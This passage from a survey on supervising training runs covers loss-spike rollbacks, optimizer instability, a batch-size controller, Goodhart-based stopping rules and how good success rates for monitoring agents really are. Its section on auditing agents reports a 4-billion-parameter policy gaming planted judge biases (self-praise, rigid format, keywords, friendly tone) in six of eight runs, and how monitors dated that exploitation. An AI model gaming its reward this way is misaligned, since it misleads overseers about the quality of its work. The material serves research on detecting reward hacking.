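EVPO did best on all four tasks. PPO beat GRPO on three of them and did slightly worse on the fourth. In most tasks, EVPO relied on the group average early in training and on the critic later. In FrozenLake, it switched back to the average when progress stalled around step 80. A threshold of zero worked better than −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2. With a positive threshold, training went well at first but later collapsed, which Pan and colleagues attribute to using the critic too little.

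EVPO's variance guarantee assumes that the developer knows the true explained variance. In practice, the method estimates it from a few answers, so it may choose the wrong baseline. The estimate also uses the same rewards as the update, so the choice of baseline depends on the sampled answers, which can introduce some bias. As the bandit examples showed, the baseline with the least variance doesn't always lead to the best policy. The gains in the table are therefore more persuasive than the guarantee, but they are peak scores, measured on only 32 problems per task.

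## Supervising the training run itself: rollbacks, stopping rules and automated monitors

Engineers rely on whole-run monitors most during pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. When something goes wrong, they can restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state.

### Loss spikes and the PaLM rule

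Pre-training reduces the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss spike is a sudden jump in this number. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes training six open language models. In one spike, the largest model's loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell from about 0.41 to less than 0.005.

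The training loss of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, spiked roughly 20 times. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, reports that the PaLM researchers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. To test whether the data alone were at fault, they also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and no spike occurred. The spikes therefore seemed to require a particular combination of data and model state.

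Skipping batches may also only delay loss spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored an earlier state of the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). The spikes came back later in training. The paper attributes them to an instability in the parameters and the optimizer's state rather than to individual batches.

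### A monitor that restarts the run

Many spikes are harmless, so a monitor has to distinguish those that will pass from those that won't. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's earlier report, describes rolling back only for wide spikes and letting training continue through narrow ones. Both reports measure a spike by

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × recent median deviation)

and count it if z exceeds 5. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. In one narrow spike in *K2-Horizon*, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step. This gave z ≈ 15, but training continued unaffected. The spike to 5.4 kept the loss above 2 for 151 steps, and the loss was still too high when that branch of the run ended, 433 steps after the spike began. The team resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike, and the new branch passed the same point without one.

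The live monitor for the largest model used a simpler test. Every 30 minutes, it examined the last 35 minutes of losses and restarted the run if ten consecutive losses were above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. The one-step spike meets neither condition.

Fixed thresholds like these need adjusting when the normal loss changes. Partway through pre-training, the team changed the data mixture, and the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 before slowly falling again. With the old thresholds, ordinary training would have met the first condition almost constantly for tens of thousands of steps, so one noisy loss above 1.2 could have caused a needless restart.

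In the table, a return to a checkpoint counts as a rollback only if it rewound the run by more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints. "Erased" spikes occurred on branches that the team later discarded. Each model's name includes its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Run | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes erased | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
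| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The 3.7B model trained through 225 spikes and needed only one rollback, so the number of spikes is a poor measure of how much intervention a run needs. In the largest model, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike. Its deepest rollback discarded about 140 billion tokens of training, a little under 1 percent of the total.

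Returning to the latest checkpoint doesn't always help, because the checkpoint may already be unstable. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the largest model jumped to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got past this point, but new spikes appeared later. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than 40 times but got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

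The monitor handled routine cases automatically, but it had no rule against returning to the same checkpoint indefinitely. The team deliberately left out such a rule so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who then decided how far back to go.

### Has prevention made rollback less necessary?

The K2 Team already used several standard precautions, including gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 5 is multiplied by 0.2. In the largest model, clipping took effect on about 1.5 percent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 percent in the second.

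Adam, the most common optimizer, divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. This average keeps a fraction β₂ of its old value at each step. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces some loss spikes to this division.

Suppose the loss near its minimum is a simple bowl with curvature h, and the effective step size is η. Each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh = 1.1, this factor is −0.1 and the distance shrinks. If the gradients then become tiny and β₂ is 0.999, the running average of squared gradients falls by 0.1 percent a step. After about 1,390 steps it is a quarter of its old value, which doubles the effective step size. The factor is now −1.2, so every update overshoots by more than the last.

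The growing gradients eventually raise the average and shrink the steps again, but slowly. In 20 training steps, the average moves only 2 percent of the way to a new, higher level with β₂ = 0.999, compared with 64 percent with β₂ = 0.95. In the paper's experiments, a small language model had seven spikes, each preceded by such a decline in the running average, and lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

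*K2-Horizon* used β₂ = 0.95 as well as clipping, and its largest model still needed 40 rollbacks. These precautions may have prevented many other spikes, but the team did not train the same model without them, so we can't tell how many.

A lower learning rate (the basic step size) is a more dependable remedy. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which a model never recovered without intervention. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but it also slowed training and led to a higher final loss.

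The timing of spikes in *K2-Horizon* is consistent with this. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout pre-training, 91 percent of spikes came in the first 40 percent of the run. The share was between 43 and 67 percent in the other runs, which kept the learning rate at its peak. The 0.9B model was also the smallest, so the learning rate may not be the only reason. After pre-training, the largest model trained for another 57,000 steps, mostly at lower learning rates, and needed three rollbacks. Rollbacks were about as frequent per step as in the second phase of pre-training, but these rollbacks rewound the run less, and the last two stages needed none.

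The gradient norm gives engineers little warning of a spike, and so little chance to prevent it. In the largest model, an increase of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm over the previous ten steps raised the odds of a spike by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9, but those steps may already be the start of the spike. Increases 11 to 100 steps beforehand had no measurable predictive value. Engineers therefore still rely on rollbacks in very large runs.

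### A learned controller called Arbiter

A controller can adjust settings during training before anything goes wrong. *Hyper-Learning for Gradient-Based Batch Size Adaptation* (MacLellan and Dong, 2022) presents one called Arbiter, which controls the batch size. Engineers often start with small batches, because some noise early in training can help a network escape poor solutions, and enlarge them later, because less noise helps it settle.

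Arbiter is a second neural network that trains alongside the first:

1. It receives a batch of validation data, which the main network does not train on, and proposes several batch sizes near the current one.
2. It combines them into a weighted average, s, using weights that it also learns.
3. A linear layer turns s into a set of multipliers A(s), which change the main network's last features from h to h + A(s) × h.
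4. The gradient of the validation loss then adjusts Arbiter's parameters and weights.
5. At the end of a set period, such as one pass through the data, the proposal with the highest weight becomes the new batch size.

The third step is needed because the validation loss has no slope with respect to the batch size, which is a whole number and doesn't appear in the network's output. The multipliers provide a slope, but it measures the effect of rescaling the features, not of training with larger batches. MacLellan and Dong argue that this is good enough if Arbiter learns to distinguish the effects of large and small batches, and leave a deeper analysis to later work.

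The tests of Arbiter used two types of network and two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Arbiter increased the batch size when training started with noisy updates (a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128) and reduced it when training started with little noise (a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 400). In every case the validation loss ended lower than with a constant batch size, but this comparison favors Arbiter because it was trained to reduce that loss. A better test started from a schedule that raised the batch size from 64 to 512 in three jumps. Letting Arbiter adjust the sizes between jumps improved accuracy on test images.

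A third experiment combined Arbiter with a method that adjusts the learning rate automatically and tends to lower it too soon. Arbiter slowed this decline, and validation error fell. These results show better final performance on small image tasks, but not that Arbiter prevents divergence. MacLellan and Dong know of no guarantee that it converges.

A controller can introduce instability. *COPUS* describes loss spikes right after the batch size increases. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but Adam's running average still reflects the old gradients, so the steps are too large until the average adjusts. In those experiments, the loss recovered within a few steps without intervention.

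### Stopping before the true reward falls

The simplest intervention is to stop training early. Engineers usually test the model at intervals on questions kept out of training, stop when the best score has not improved for a set number of tests (the "patience"), and restore the best checkpoint. If the scores are 60, 64, 67, 66, 65 and 66 and the patience is three, they stop after the sixth test and restore the third checkpoint.

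A short patience leads to false alarms. If noise gives a slowly improving model an even chance of failing to beat its best score at each test, it has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The main drawback of a longer patience is the extra computation, because the engineer returns to the best checkpoint anyway.

This works only if the tests measure true reward. If the grader is the reward model the policy trains against, its score can keep rising while true reward falls, as Gao and colleagues found, so the rule would never stop the run. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule that needs only a limit on how far the proxy and true rewards can differ, with no measurements of true reward during training.

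They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle θ between their directions.

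Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, this also increases the true reward at first. When the point reaches a side of the shape, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, draw the proxy's direction as straight up, with length 1, and suppose the true reward is at most 30 degrees away from it. If the point slides at 50 degrees from vertical, each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos 50° = 0.64. In the worst case, the true reward leans 30 degrees the other way, so the movement is 80 degrees from it and still raises it by cos 80° = 0.17. At the next side, the point may have to slide at 70 degrees. The proxy still rises by 0.34 per unit, but true reward could now change by cos 100° = −0.17. The danger begins at 60 degrees, where the proxy rises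 by 0.5 per unit, which is sin 30°. The general rule is to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

If the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, the rule picks the stopping point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. If that ratio sometimes rises, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a fall in true reward. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than the assumed θ.

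This protection can mean missing further gains in the true reward. In the example, if the true reward leaned 30 degrees towards the slide instead of away from it, continuing would raise the true reward by cos 40° = 0.77 per unit, but the rule would still stop.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they constructed both rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but using it sacrificed an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. They recommend it mainly when avoiding a fall is essential. For a language model, each partial answer is a separate situation, so the frequencies could only be estimated from samples, which would take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Estimating θ would also require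 some reliable information about true reward.

### Agents that look for reward hacking

A language model can read a policy's answers and look for signs that the policy has found a flaw in its judge. To test such a monitor, researchers need to know when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaws themselves. One judge scored each answer properly, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a rigid format, a friendly closing phrase or self-praise.

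They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and giving medical advice. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never exploited the friendly tone in instruction-following or the format in medical advice, probably because it rarely wrote that way in those tasks.

They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference, and used the earliest and latest as a range. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Within each task, it began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers, probably because the feature spread along with those answers, as some of Egashira and colleagues' trigger phrases did. Exploitation also began sooner with a larger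 bonus. For the word bias in medical advice, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

Exploiting a bias lowered the model's score on a separate instruction-following test. The model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bias, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after exploiting one.

The auditing agent saw the questions, answers, grading criteria and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed at a shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it began. The table compares its estimates with those of a general coding agent and of a simpler monitor that read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

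| Planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Auditing agent | Coding agent (Claude Opus) | Simple monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medical, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | none |
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | none |
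| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | none |

The auditing agent found the exploitation in all six runs and was never more than six steps outside the range. It cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for the coding agent. The simple monitor missed the exploitation in half the runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. Another coding agent flagged self-praise in medical advice 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the exploit.

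These results are less useful for live monitoring than they look. The agents examined the logs after training had finished, so an estimate of step 86 doesn't mean that the agent would have raised an alarm at that step, when it had no later answers for comparison. In addition, all six runs contained exploitation, so an agent that always reported it would have missed none. Wang and colleagues did not test the agents on the two runs where the policy ignored the bias, or on the runs without a bias, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

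Exploits can also be very rare early on. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that only 19 of 174,760 answers from an untrained policy contained any of 14 known kinds of exploit. A monitor that reads a few dozen answers would almost certainly see no exploits. The paper therefore measures, before training, which exploits the judge accepts and how often the policy produces them.

### What a 79 percent success rate means

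OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how agents perform in the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents complete a task without human help: 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

A monitor that is right about 79 percent of runs can still miss every failure. If 79 of 100 runs are healthy, an agent that always reports that nothing is wrong will be right 79 times. To judge a monitor, we need to know separately how many failures it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

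Even a low rate of false alarms matters when checks are frequent. The *K2-Horizon* monitor checked the loss 48 times a day. If each check had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the run would restart needlessly about once every two days. A restart loses a little training time, so engineers can tolerate some false alarms. Abandoning a run or replacing its reward is much more disruptive and calls for stronger evidence.

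### Runs with and without a monitor

None of these studies trains identical large models with and without a live monitor. The stopping rule comes closest to a controlled test, since stopping early just selects an earlier point on the same training path, but it was tested only in small simulated worlds. MacLellan and Dong compare training with and without their controller, but they use small image networks whose training wasn't failing.

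The discarded branches in *K2-Horizon* show that some spikes lasted for hundreds of steps and that an earlier restart could avoid them. But each branch ended when the run went back to a checkpoint, so we don't know how many would have recovered without help. A direct test would copy the run at the start of each wide spike, let one copy continue and roll the other back. It would need many spikes or several seeds, because chance alone can decide whether a run spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, two runs of a 162-million-parameter model differed only in their random seed, and only one spiked.
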